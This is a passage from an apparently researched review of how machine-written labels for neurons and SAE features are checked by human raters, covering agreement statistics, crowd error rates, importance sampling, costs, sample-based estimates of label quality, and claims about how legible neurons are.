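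Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron was a meaningful unit. The last row, which matters more for spot-checks, shows that at least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, whose sentences no neuron had selected. Some of those patterns were probably real, since sentences from one collection often share topics, but they could not have described any neuron. The annotators also differed widely, with one finding 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another finding 1.6.

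These results concern whole-sentence responses in an older model, and the annotators came up with their own patterns instead of judging a label. SAE features may be less prone to the illusion, because SAEs are meant to separate the meanings that neurons mix together. But what a feature appears to mean still depends on the choice of text, as the "Hello Tom" example shows, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' recommendation to test an interpretation on several datasets applies to SAE features too.

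Vague wording makes it even easier for a label to pass. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", may or may not include question marks. A rater with the examples on screen can choose whichever reading fits the examples, but someone who later sees only the label can't tell which reading the rater accepted.

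*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, examined the reasoning that models write out before an answer and concluded that plausibility to people and measured faithfulness need not improve together. If the same holds for labels, an explainer that writes better could raise human approval of the labels without making them more precise.

Reading the machine's summary before the examples may make raters too strict rather than too generous, according to a small amount of evidence from Kim and colleagues. One of their three experts read the summaries first and later reversed three judgements, while the two who began with the examples showed no such effect. In the case described in most detail, the expert read the summary "missing", searched for that pattern, found few matches and marked the label as needing revision. The summary had led the expert to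 search too narrowly, and a closer look turned up paraphrases such as "citation omitted", so the expert accepted the label. This evidence, from only one person and three labels, is a reason to put the examples first, but it doesn't explain why broad labels pass.

### When a loose label is good enough

Defenders of machine labelling can reply that nobody needs to treat a label as exact. Huang and colleagues themselves accept that labels can help in exploring hypotheses about a model, and Ronge and colleagues note that researchers at Anthropic have described automated labels as only hypotheses.

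The reply is sound for search. A researcher interested in deception can look up every label that mentions it, open the features and read their examples. If a label is too broad, the researcher loses a few minutes. It is worse if a relevant feature has the wrong label, because the search will miss it, but the researcher would have been no better off without labels.

Imprecise labels also do little harm if they lead to a claim that people can test without the feature. Dugan and colleagues cite work in which SAE features suggested that news articles that mention surprise or shock tend to get more engagement, and that reviews that mention food safety problems tend to come with lower restaurant ratings. Anyone can test these ideas directly on the articles and reviews, and the result holds even if the original feature responded to something slightly different.

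The criticism of feature names only partly applies to steering, which means setting a feature to an artificially high value to change what the model writes. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that steering can work with a feature named after its strongest examples, because steering uses only the high activations that the name describes.

The reply fails for monitoring. The same post gives the example of a rule that shuts down an AI system when its "code error" feature is too active. Because the feature also responds to many things that aren't code errors, the rule would produce too many false alarms, and raising the threshold would let some real errors through. When a label has low recall, the feature is active on inputs that don't fit the label, which causes false alarms. Low precision means the feature is inactive on some inputs that do fit, so the monitor misses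 them. A monitor with the average figures from the audit of GPT-2 XL would be wrong in half of its alarms and would miss 36% of the cases it was meant to catch. The missed cases are more dangerous because no alarm prompts anyone to investigate them.

Imprecise labels also cause problems when they are given as the reason for a decision about someone. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text that explains each verdict through labelled features, so that a student or peer reviewer accused of using AI can contest it. If a label is too broad, the accused person may dispute a writing habit that played no part in the verdict. This can happen even when the feature performs well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect machine labels even among the features most useful for classifying text.

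Finally, a loose label is a poor guide to changing a model. In a separate experiment by Huang and colleagues, neurons chosen by their labels affected most tasks about as much as neurons chosen at random.

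## How often do raters disagree or err, and what does an accurate check cost?

Raters can expose a label that is too broad by marking where the concept is present, but only if they mark the inputs correctly. Studies often report how much raters agree with each other, which takes only a second rater. To find out how often raters are right, researchers need the correct answers from another source.

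### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters who approve almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither of them reads the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the same agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

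Suppose two raters judge the same 100 labels. Each calls 90 of them good, and they give the same verdict on 90 of the 100. If they had rated at random at those rates, both would have said "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and "bad" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Kappa is much lower than 90% in this example because the raters often disagree about which labels to reject. Both raters approve 85 labels and both reject 5, and each rejects another 5 that the other approves. So when one rater rejects a label, the other approves it half the time, which is poor agreement if the purpose of the check is to find bad labels.

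Kappa also depends on the share of labels that each rater calls good. If each rater had called half of the labels good, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kappas from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

### Two researchers and 40 features

The two researchers who rated 40 features in *From Input to Output*, published in September 2026, agreed well by this measure. They made the same pass decision on 37 (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.826. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 57% agreement, compared with 82% in the example above. The sample mixed low-scoring and high-scoring features, so the raters could not agree simply by approving nearly everything.

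The raters agreed about plausibility. Each feature came with a short account of how the text that activates it relates to the words it makes more likely. For instance, one feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. A pass meant that a rater found this account plausible, and did not involve measuring the label's precision or recall.

The same raters agreed less when they classified how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs. The options were "Equivalent" (both express the same concept), "Shift" (the concepts differ but have a supported connection) and "Break" (no supported connection). The raters chose the same category for 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.576.

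The paper's examples suggest why this was harder. A feature that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" counts as Equivalent. One that responds to legal citations and promotes "Code", "enacted" and "statutes" counts as a Shift, though a reasonable person could easily call it Equivalent too.

The raters also seem to have drawn the category boundaries differently. A kappa of 0.576 with 70% agreement implies chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who used three categories in the same proportions would agree by chance at least a third of the time, so these two must have used them in different proportions. This matters for one of the paper's main findings, that 70.7% of 215 features were not Equivalent. A language model helped with that classification and the researchers reviewed it. The percentage depends on the rater if people mostly disagree about whether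 a feature is Equivalent or Shift, but it hardly changes if they mostly disagree about whether it is Shift or Break.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that arises because raters see the same incomplete evidence. Suppose that 60 of 100 labels are exact, 10 are obviously wrong, and 30 are too broad in ways that do not show in the top-activating examples. Two careful raters who see only those examples will reject the 10 and approve the other 90. Their kappa is 1, yet a third of the labels they approved are wrong. Adding more raters would not help, because they would see the same examples.

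When a question has one right answer, disagreement between raters is better evidence of their error rate than agreement is. At least one of two raters is wrong whenever they differ, so two raters who disagree on 30% of items have an average error rate of at least 15%. Agreement doesn't limit how high the error rate could be, because raters who never disagree could still be wrong about any number of items.

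People and machines can also agree because they make the same mistakes. The automatic score in *From Input to Output* matched one researcher's pass decisions on 95% of features and the other's on 92.5%, about as often as the researchers matched each other. This is good evidence that the score can substitute for their judgments of plausibility. But the percentages would be just as high if both researchers and the model that produced the score had overlooked the same problem.

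### How often crowd workers are wrong

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured rater error directly in *Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of the 2025 preprint that introduced the marking task for image networks. They took the correct answers from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people had already sorted into classes. For each of ten neurons, Mechanical Turk workers looked at 600 images and marked those that contained the concept in the neuron's label. Nine workers judged each image, and their judgments were wrong about 23% of the time when compared with the ImageNet classes.

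In the preprint, Oikarinen and colleagues reported a much lower error rate, 13%, from a smaller test with five neurons and clear concepts such as "lizard". The larger test, which found 23%, also favoured classes with little ambiguity, so vague concepts are unlikely to explain most of its errors. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the ImageNet labels. Still, the estimate rose from 13% to 23% between two versions of the study, which is a reason not to treat either number as a constant of human judgement.

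The researchers accepted only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Each task paid five cents and took about 15 seconds for 15 images, or roughly one second per image.

Their agreement was also low, with a Fleiss's kappa (a similar statistic for more than two raters) of 0.395. That is still higher than the error rate would suggest. If each worker had made independent mistakes on 23% of images, whatever the images showed, kappa would have been at most (1 − 2 × 0.23)², or 0.29. So the mistakes were probably uneven, for example because several workers found the same images misleading. This limits how much a majority vote can help, since voting doesn't remove a mistake that most of the voters share.

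### What errors do to rare concepts

An error rate of 23% may sound tolerable for a crowd, but it is disastrous when the concept is rare. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images and 50 of them show a lizard. A rater with this error rate correctly marks about 39 of the 50. The same rater also marks 23% of the other 49,950 images, which adds about 11,490 false lizards. A majority vote helps, but not nearly enough, even if the raters err independently:

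| Raters per image | Error rate after a majority vote | Lizards found | False lizards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 39 | 11,490 |
| 3 | 13.4% | 43 | 6,710 |
| 9 | 3.5% | 48 | 1,750 |

The check would still fail at the preprint's error rate of 13%. One rater would produce about 44 true marks and 6,494 false ones, and a majority vote of three raters would still leave about 2,300 false marks. For true and false marks to be equal in number, a rater would have to be wrong only about once in a thousand images.

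These false marks can make a perfect label look worthless. If a neuron were active at the same strength on all 50 lizard images and no others, the label "lizard" would have a true correlation of 1 with its activations. The measured correlation would be only 0.04 using one rater's marks, and 0.07 using the majority vote of three raters.

The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that mistakes are equally likely on every image. People presumably confuse lizards with salamanders more often than with lorries, and most images in a large dataset look nothing like a lizard. On the other hand, many SAE features are much rarer than one input in a thousand. Paulo and colleagues' figure of less than 0.01% of text would correspond to fewer than five images in the example.

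### Choosing which images to show

*Beyond Top Activations* combines three ideas to make such a check affordable. It defines a label's quality as a correlation over the whole dataset, shows people mainly the images that affect this correlation, and treats their answers as uncertain evidence.

The correlation can be written as an average:

ρ = (1/N) Σ ā_i c̄_i

where N is the number of images, ā_i is the neuron's activation on image i, and c̄_i records whether the image contains the concept. Both are standardised, which means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Correlation passes the sanity checks that Oikarinen and colleagues had set for such measures in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

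Because ρ is an average, it can be estimated from a sample instead of all 50,000 images. The activations take little compute, so people only need to judge whether each sampled image contains the concept. But if only 50 of the 50,000 images contain a lizard, a simple random sample of 180 has about an 84% chance of including none of them, in which case the correlation can't be calculated.

Importance sampling solves this by choosing some images more often than others and correcting for it afterwards. It multiplies each image's contribution by p/q, where p is the probability of picking that image in a simple random draw and q is the probability under importance sampling.

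A small example shows that the correction works. In a set of 1,000 images, each has a p of 0.001, and 10 show lizards. If the sampling probabilities are chosen so that half of all draws are lizards, each lizard has a q of 0.05 and therefore a weight (p/q) of 0.02. A sample of 100 draws will contain about 50 lizards, and their weighted share is (50 × 0.02)/100, or 1%, which is the true share. The estimate then rests on about 50 lizard draws, compared with about one if every image were equally likely to be drawn.

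The estimate varies least if q, the probability of showing people an image, is proportional to |ā_i c̄_i|, the size of the image's contribution to the correlation. The researchers know the activation but not yet whether the concept is present, so they approximate the latter with SigLIP, a model that, like CLIP, measures how well an image matches a text.

The guess determines 80% of the sampling probability, and the other 20% is spread evenly over the dataset, so raters can still see an image that SigLIP wrongly scores low. The even share also keeps q at or above a fifth of p, so no image can have a weight above 5 and dominate the result.

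According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this method needs about 13 times fewer images than simple random sampling for the same accuracy. The reduction depends heavily on how well SigLIP recognises the concept, so the method helps most with concepts that a model could have recognised without people. The researchers simulated samples of 180 images, with correct answers from ImageNet, and measured relative error, the difference between the estimated and true correlations as a percentage of the true one. For neurons whose concepts SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, the average error fell from 68% to 9%. Where SigLIP did little better than guessing, it fell only from 27.1% to 26.8%.

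### Pooling uncertain answers

A majority vote turns two yeses and one no into a plain yes, exactly as it does with three yeses. Bayesian pooling keeps the difference. It starts with a prior, the probability before anyone looks that the concept is present, and updates it with each answer:

posterior odds = prior odds × (0.77/0.23)^(yes answers − no answers)

The fraction comes from the raters' 23% error rate. Each yes multiplies the odds by about 3.35, and each no divides them by the same number.

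In one version, every image has the same prior probability of containing the concept, 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. That probability rises to only 15% after two yeses and one no, and to 66% after three yeses. The correlation is calculated from these probabilities instead of a yes or no for each image. A single yes is more likely to be wrong than right because most images do not contain a rare concept.

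In the other version, SigLIP sets a separate prior for each image. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that this pooling cuts the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Combined with importance sampling, it makes the whole evaluation about 40 times cheaper.

The formula assumes that every worker has the same error rate on every image, although the agreement figures suggest otherwise. The researchers also tried a version in which the error rate varied with the image and the concept, but it did slightly worse. They suspect that even nine answers were too few to estimate a separate error rate for each image.

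### What a check costs and how accurate it is

Each task costs six cents, including a one-cent fee to the platform, and covers 15 images. A single judgement therefore costs 0.4 cents. The cost of checking one label for one neuron follows from the number of judgements:

| Method | Images | Raters per image | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check of the dataset | 50,000 | 3 | about $600 |
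| Importance sampling and pooling, 2025 preprint | 90 | 2 | $0.72 |
| Importance sampling and pooling, final version | 180 | 3 | $2.16 |

The check in the final version costs three times as much as the preprint's and is less accurate. In their smaller test, Oikarinen and colleagues expected a relative error of about 16% with the uniform prior and 12% with SigLIP's. With more neurons and more mistakes by raters, the expected errors rose to about 25% and 20%. If a label's true correlation is 0.20, an estimate will typically be off by 0.05 with the uniform prior and 0.04 with SigLIP's.

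That is accurate enough to compare labelling methods over a hundred neurons, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but not to rank two similar labels or to certify a particular label that someone wants to rely on.

At $2.16 each, checking a million labels would cost $2.16 million, while Paulo and colleagues estimated that a machine could write them for $200. Checking a sample of 300 would cost about $650, which most research groups could afford. Checking labels for text features would probably cost more, because a worker can glance at a photograph in a second but needs longer to read a passage and decide whether it contains, say, an ironic apology.

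### Which labelling methods did best

*Beyond Top Activations* used this procedure to compare five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16. Checking all 1,000 labels cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with simple random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

The table gives the average correlation over both networks, with each kind of prior.

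| Method | How it finds a label | Uniform prior | SigLIP prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Picks the concept that best fits the whole range of activations | 0.114 | 0.213 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Picks the word that CLIP matches best to the activating images | 0.098 | 0.146 |
| INVERT | Picks the ImageNet class, or group of classes, that the neuron separates best from other images | 0.081 | 0.132 |
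| MAIA | Has an AI agent study activating images and test ideas on new or edited ones | 0.072 | 0.113 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Has a language model describe the top-activating images | 0.085 | 0.104 |

Linear Explanations ranked first with either prior. It can describe a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, but in this comparison it had to choose one. The two newest methods, which rely on language models, did no better than simpler ones that pick a concept from a list. The researchers give two reasons. The newer methods focus on strong activations, so their labels are often too specific to fit weaker ones, and the quality of their descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. A plausibility rating would probably have missed the first problem, because it uses only the images that activate the neuron most strongly. MAIA sometimes produced the best label of any method, such as "Vibrant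 Green Elements in Nature", but at other times it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters could not check against a photograph.

Even the best average correlation was only about 0.2. This doesn't necessarily mean the labels were bad, because some neurons have no good short label. One ResNet-50 neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, so any single concept will miss much of its activity. Several ViT-B-16 neurons had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to mountain goats and ibexes. SAE features are meant to be more like the goat neuron. The researchers accept that methods based on language models might do better on SAE features, so the ranking of methods may not carry over.

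### How much of the result is human?

The cheap check relies partly on SigLIP, a model that helps to choose the images people see and, in the more accurate version, also supplies the prior. The choice of images is less worrying because the p/q weights correct for it. Only the raters' answers can correct a bad prior, and three raters don't provide many answers.

If SigLIP gives an image a 1% chance of containing the concept and all three raters say the concept is there, the pooled probability is only 27%. If SigLIP gives a 99% chance and all three raters say the concept is absent, the pooled probability is still 73%. These results are reasonable given a 23% error rate, but in both cases the pooled probability still favors SigLIP's answer over the raters' unanimous one.

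The choice of prior strongly affected the scores. For Linear Explanations on ViT-B-16, the same human answers gave an average correlation of 0.10 with the uniform prior and 0.25 with the SigLIP prior. The choice also affected the comparison between the top two methods. Linear Explanations was significantly better than CLIP-Dissect on both networks with the SigLIP prior, but on neither with the uniform prior.

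The version of Linear Explanations in the study learned its labels from SigLIP's predictions of which concepts are in which images. SigLIP was also used to score a longer list of methods and choose the five that entered the human study. A method that learned from SigLIP may well gain an advantage when SigLIP's predictions contribute to the score.

This doesn't overturn the result. Linear Explanations also had the highest score on both networks with plain majority votes, which use no prior, and with the uniform prior it was still significantly better than the other three methods. In a separate test, the researchers used the labels to find neurons that could recognise classes from other datasets. Linear Explanations did best there too, though it led by only 0.001 on one of the three datasets. It is probably the best of the five methods, but the human evidence does not establish by how much.

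According to *Beyond Top Activations*, relying on SigLIP alone gives about 15% more error than the human study. In the Mechanical Turk test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per label pooled without it. The main study collected 540 per label, so human judgements alone would probably have been less accurate than SigLIP, the model they might be supposed to verify. Human judgements alone became the best option only above about 1,000 per label, which cost $4 per label.

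Those comparisons use ImageNet classes, which SigLIP recognises well. People would presumably do better relative to SigLIP on concepts it recognises poorly. A check that relies on a model in this way does not rest on human judgement alone, and whether it can end the trust regress is a separate question.

### Crowd workers or experts

People who know the task agree much more often than crowd workers do. When three of the researchers judged a smaller set of images for the same ten neurons, their Fleiss's kappa was 0.774, compared with 0.395 for the crowd workers. In the main study, which used labels from the five methods instead of clear ImageNet classes, the crowd's kappa dropped to 0.274 for ResNet-50 and 0.191 for ViT-B-16. Some of that disagreement came from vague labels, which people can only guess how to apply.

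But experts don't always agree closely. The three experts who judged SAE labels for Kim and colleagues had kappas of only 0.481 to 0.663. Their task was harder than recognizing a lizard, and the researchers in the image study may have agreed partly because they had designed the task together.

Nobody in these studies measured the experts' error rate, so their value for money is uncertain. Crowd workers cost less per judgement, but they may cost more for the same accuracy. Suppose an expert is wrong about 5% of the time. Matching that would take a majority vote of seven crowd workers, at 2.8 cents per image, and would work only if their mistakes were independent. An expert who earned $60 an hour and also spent one second per image would cost 1.7 cents per image.

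A larger crowd may not help with specialised labels. For example, one feature on Neuronpedia responds to code in the programming language Dart. Most crowd workers can't tell Dart from Java and would mark both, so the correct label "Dart code" would get a poor score. They could easily apply the label "computer code", but it is too broad. The researchers warn that crowdsourced evaluation may favour simple descriptions over ones that require domain knowledge, and they recommend expert raters for such cases.

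Experts would still need the sampling and pooling methods. If 50 of 50,000 images show lizards, an expert who is wrong 5% of the time would find 47 or 48 of them and wrongly mark about 2,500 other images as lizards.

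## What does a random sample say about millions of labels?

A careful human check costs a dollar or two per label, which makes checking a million labels impractical. Reviewers can instead check a random sample and use the share of bad labels in it to estimate the share among the rest. Pollsters and factory inspectors use the same method, and it is more reliable than the tiny fraction inspected might suggest.

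### Why 400 labels can stand for ten million

Suppose a researcher draws n labels at random from a total of N and finds that a share p of them is bad. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] × √[(N − n)/(N − 1)]

The first square root depends only on the sample. The second depends on the fraction of labels inspected, and it stays close to 1 unless the sample is a sizeable part of the whole. The margin is widest when p is one half. With a sample of 400, it is then 4.8 percentage points for a population of ten thousand labels and 4.9 for ten million. If 10% of the sample is bad, the margin is 2.9 points in both cases.

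A spot-check can be informative even if it covers only 0.004% of the labels, so the small share is not in itself a good objection. A better one is that precision improves slowly as the sample grows. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels, and reducing it from 4.9 points to 0.5 takes about 40,000. The formula also assumes that every label had the same chance of selection and that the rater judged each one correctly, and in practice both assumptions often fail.

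### What a clean sample leaves open

If the rater finds no bad labels at all, the formula gives a margin of zero, which can't be right. The better approach is to work out how common bad labels could be before a clean sample became surprising. If a share p of all labels is bad, the chance that n random ones are all good is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

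This approximation is called the rule of three. If 300 sampled labels contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 bad labels in a million. Lowering the limit to 100 in a million would take a sample of about 30,000 labels with no errors.

Small samples require the exact formula, and the failure rates it allows can be high. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compared three designs across 81 SAEs, with five human judgements on each SAE. If the raters had approved all five features from one SAE, up to 45% of its roughly 131,000 features could still have failed the same test. The 135 judgements per design were enough to compare the designs, but five judgements are very weak evidence about any one SAE that somebody might download.

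### Features that the sample misses

Suppose 100 features in a million matter for safety, perhaps because they are active when the model deceives someone. The chance that a random sample of 400 features contains any of them is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^400, or about 4%. The sample would need about 30,000 features to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and it would still contain only three of the 100 on average.

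Searching the labels for words such as "deception" is far more efficient than random sampling for finding relevant features, but it misses any relevant feature with the wrong label. A random sample will almost certainly miss that feature too.

*Jumping Ahead* also contains a real example of a small group that matters, the SAE features that are active on more than 10% of all tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these tend to be less interpretable. They make up less than 0.06% of an SAE's features, or at most about 79 out of 131,000, so a random sample of 400 has at best a 21% chance of including one. But in an SAE with 79 such features and 150 features active on the average token, they would make up at least 5% of what someone sees when reading the active features token by token.

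An ordinary random sample gives every feature equal weight, however often it is active, so it can estimate the share of all labels that are bad. Someone who wants to know how often a reader will meet a bad label should instead sample features in proportion to how often they are active. The two error rates could be very different.

Neither rate shows which labels are wrong, and the more labels an explanation relies on, the more likely it is to include a wrong one. If 5% of labels are wrong and errors are independent, a researcher's account of some behaviour that uses 20 labels has a 64% chance of including at least one wrong label.

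### Correcting for the rater's mistakes

A rater who misses bad labels makes the whole set look better than it is, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and their standard correction applies here:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

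The observed rate is the share of labels the rater rejects. Sensitivity is the share of bad labels the rater rejects, and specificity is the share of good labels the rater approves.

Suppose a rater catches only 40% of bad labels, because many are too broad in ways that the examples don't show, but approves 98% of good ones. If the rater rejects 40 of 400 labels, or 10%, the true share of bad labels is (0.10 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.98 − 1), or about 21%. The sample contains about 84 bad labels, of which the rater rejected 34 and approved 50. The other six rejections were good labels.

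Rater errors can also raise the estimated share of bad labels. If only 5% of labels were bad, but raters misjudged 23% of good labels and 23% of bad ones, as crowd workers did with images in *Beyond Top Activations*, they would reject about 26% of all labels.

Correcting the estimate by dividing by 0.38 also widens the margin of error, from 2.9 points to almost 8. Reducing it to 2.9 again would take nearly 2,800 labels instead of 400. Missed errors also weaken the conclusion from a sample with no rejections. If raters catch 40% of bad labels, a sample of 300 with no rejections is consistent with up to 2.5% of all labels being bad, or 25,000 in a million.

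The estimate also depends heavily on the rater's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers rarely measure. In the example, if sensitivity were 0.6 instead of 0.4, the estimate would fall to 14%, and if it were 0.3, the estimate would rise to 29%. If specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.98, the estimate would be zero, because a rater who rejects one good label in ten would reject 40 out of 400 labels even if all of them were good.

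Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires a set of labels already known to be good or bad. The image study could take such a set from ImageNet, but Kim and colleagues point out that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations to compare with.

Researchers can build part of a reference by planting bad labels among the real ones. Oikarinen and Weng did something similar with random words, but a rater who spots a random word may still accept a label that is slightly too broad. The planted labels would therefore have to include near misses, and someone would have to establish that those were wrong. If raters see only top-activating examples, they may reject overly broad labels no more often than exact ones. Then sensitivity plus specificity equals 1, the formula divides by zero, and no sample size can recover the true rate. Labels may also be misleading by design, which would violate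 the assumption of random error behind all these calculations.

### Choosing which labels to draw

Most labels in a simple random sample will be of the most common kind. Stratified sampling divides the labels into groups and draws a set number from each, which helps when one group is small but important, or likely to contain many errors.

Suppose 100,000 of a million labels have low automatic scores. A researcher checks 200 low-scoring labels and finds 80 bad ones (40%), then checks 200 of the others and finds 10 (5%). In the combined sample, 90 of 400 labels are bad, but 22.5% is far too high an estimate for the full set, because low-scoring labels make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the full set. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimate of 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5%, or 8.5%.

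The margin on that overall figure is 2.8 points, about what a simple random sample of 400 would give. The estimate for the low-scoring group is more precise than it would be with a simple random sample. Its margin is 7 points, compared with 15 for the roughly 40 low-scoring labels that a simple random sample would have included. The results for the 40 features in *From Input to Output* would need the same weighting to estimate an overall pass rate, since the researchers deliberately mixed low, middle and high scores.

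Kim and colleagues use stratified sampling within each feature. They divide its activating examples into four groups by strength and take five from each, so an expert sees both weak and strong activations. This should make each verdict more accurate, but it doesn't increase the number of features people examine. Their software also uses a classifier to suggest typical or difficult features for review, and the error rate among those features is not an estimate of the rate among the rest.

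Samples are most misleading when they include only labels that already score well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that only a small minority of OpenAI's GPT-2 labels scored well. A person could inspect and approve all of those and still learn nothing about the rest.

Sampling only high-scoring labels is reasonable if nobody will use the others. Huang and colleagues did this to test a claim about high-scoring labels, so their precision of 0.64 applies only to that group. Precision is presumably lower across all GPT-2 XL labels.

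An estimate also stops applying when the labels change. Retraining an SAE, or training a larger one, produces a different set of features, so the old sample no longer represents them. A new explainer changes the labels but not the features, so a rater can judge the old and new labels for the same features together. This makes a small improvement easier to detect than it would be with two separate samples. Rating a fresh sample of 400 labels for each of the 81 SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* would take 32,400 judgements, or 540 hours at a minute each.

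### How much people have inspected

The studies in the table gave people different tasks, some unrelated to checking machine-written labels, but together they show how much human inspection there has been.

| Study | Inspected by people | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 162 features and neurons | 4,096 features and 512 neurons | 3.5% |
| Typical SAE study, according to Kim and colleagues | Around 100 features | 16,384 to 262,144 features | 0.6% to 0.04% |
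| Huang and colleagues | Test sentences for 300 labels | 307,200 labels | 0.1% |
| EleutherAI | 35 features | About 132,000 features per SAE | 0.03% at most |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | 405 features | About 10.6 million features in 81 SAEs | 0.004% |
| Templeton and colleagues | "A number of examples" | About 39 million features in three SAEs | Unknown |

The shares in the last column are a poor guide to precision. Rajamanoharan and colleagues inspected a far smaller share than Bricken and colleagues did, but in a simple random sample their 405 judgements would give a margin of error of about 5 points, compared with about 8 points for Bricken and colleagues' 162. The margin for EleutherAI's 35 features would be 17 points, and EleutherAI acknowledged the wide error bars on its human results. No margin can be calculated for Templeton and colleagues because they did not report a number.

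Inspecting every label would remove sampling error, but at a minute per label, a million labels would take one person about 16,700 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. The largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, with 34 million features, would take more than 300 years. A minute per label is also optimistic. In Kim and colleagues' system, an expert has twenty examples, three explanations and nine scores to consider for each feature. The marking task in *Beyond Top Activations* takes 540 judgements of about a second each, or nine minutes per label, so a million labels would take 150,000 hours. Even with a small sample, time and money limited that study to a few models and layers, mostly later layers of networks trained on ImageNet.

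Machines are cheaper than people, usually by a wide margin. At July 2024 prices, EleutherAI estimated that labelling a million features would cost $160 with the small model GPT-4o mini and $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For every five test examples per feature, scoring by detection or fuzzing would cost $125 with GPT-4o mini or $2,540 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and scoring by simulation would cost $4,700 or $96,000. Paying a person $20 an hour to spend a minute on each label would cost about $333,000, roughly a hundred times the cost of labelling with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

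Inspecting every label is more practical for small SAEs. At a minute per feature, one person could check 16,384 features in 273 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work, although Kim and colleagues call manual inspection infeasible at typical scales. This would give a verdict on every label, which no sample can do, but the work would have to be repeated for the next SAE.

### Goodfire's claim about legible neurons

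In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which gives a far more optimistic estimate than any earlier study of neurons. Cammarata argued that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, without first training an SAE. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Based on "preliminary audits" of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

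Cammarata doesn't say how many neurons these percentages are based on or how Goodfire selected the neurons. Cammarata adds in a footnote that, judging by strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the sets examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but that these were "relatively small samples". Goodfire did the inspection itself, with some help from software. Cammarata mentions a tool that labeled a Titanic neuron as also having unrelated functions. The neuron was often detecting that the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

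A small sample could still support the claim. OpenAI's 2023 project, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. If Goodfire had drawn only 30 poles at random and found one main job in 27 of them, the 95% interval would run from 73% to 98%, so chance could not explain the difference from 1.7%. Newer models, better tools and a different standard might explain it. So might the way the neurons were selected, because no margin of error applies to neurons that a researcher came across while browsing.

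Sample size matters much more for estimating the size of the small group that nobody understands yet. Three failures in a random sample of 100 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles, two per neuron, so the number of failures could be anywhere from roughly 20,000 to 280,000 poles.

The standard for counting a feature as "one thing" is also loose. Cammarata calls the percentage a broad pointer and says that it changes with that standard and with how far into the weak activations one looks. Early reviewers had felt unanchored when the essay gave no number. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error, but two raters with different ideas of "one thing" would still be measuring different properties.

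A neuron with a single function can also have a bad label. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports Cammarata's general view, although they counted cases rather than neurons, and one neuron can contribute different concepts in different cases. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's effect is easy to understand in both cases, but its machine-written description does not mention John.

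Goodfire's November follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), did test descriptions. AI agents experimented on neurons and described them, and a judge model then used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time. However, the comparison was with random text, which seldom contains the near misses that expose a broad label, and the judge was another model. This is better evidence than an informal audit that the descriptions carry information, but it doesn't show how many of them a careful person would reject.

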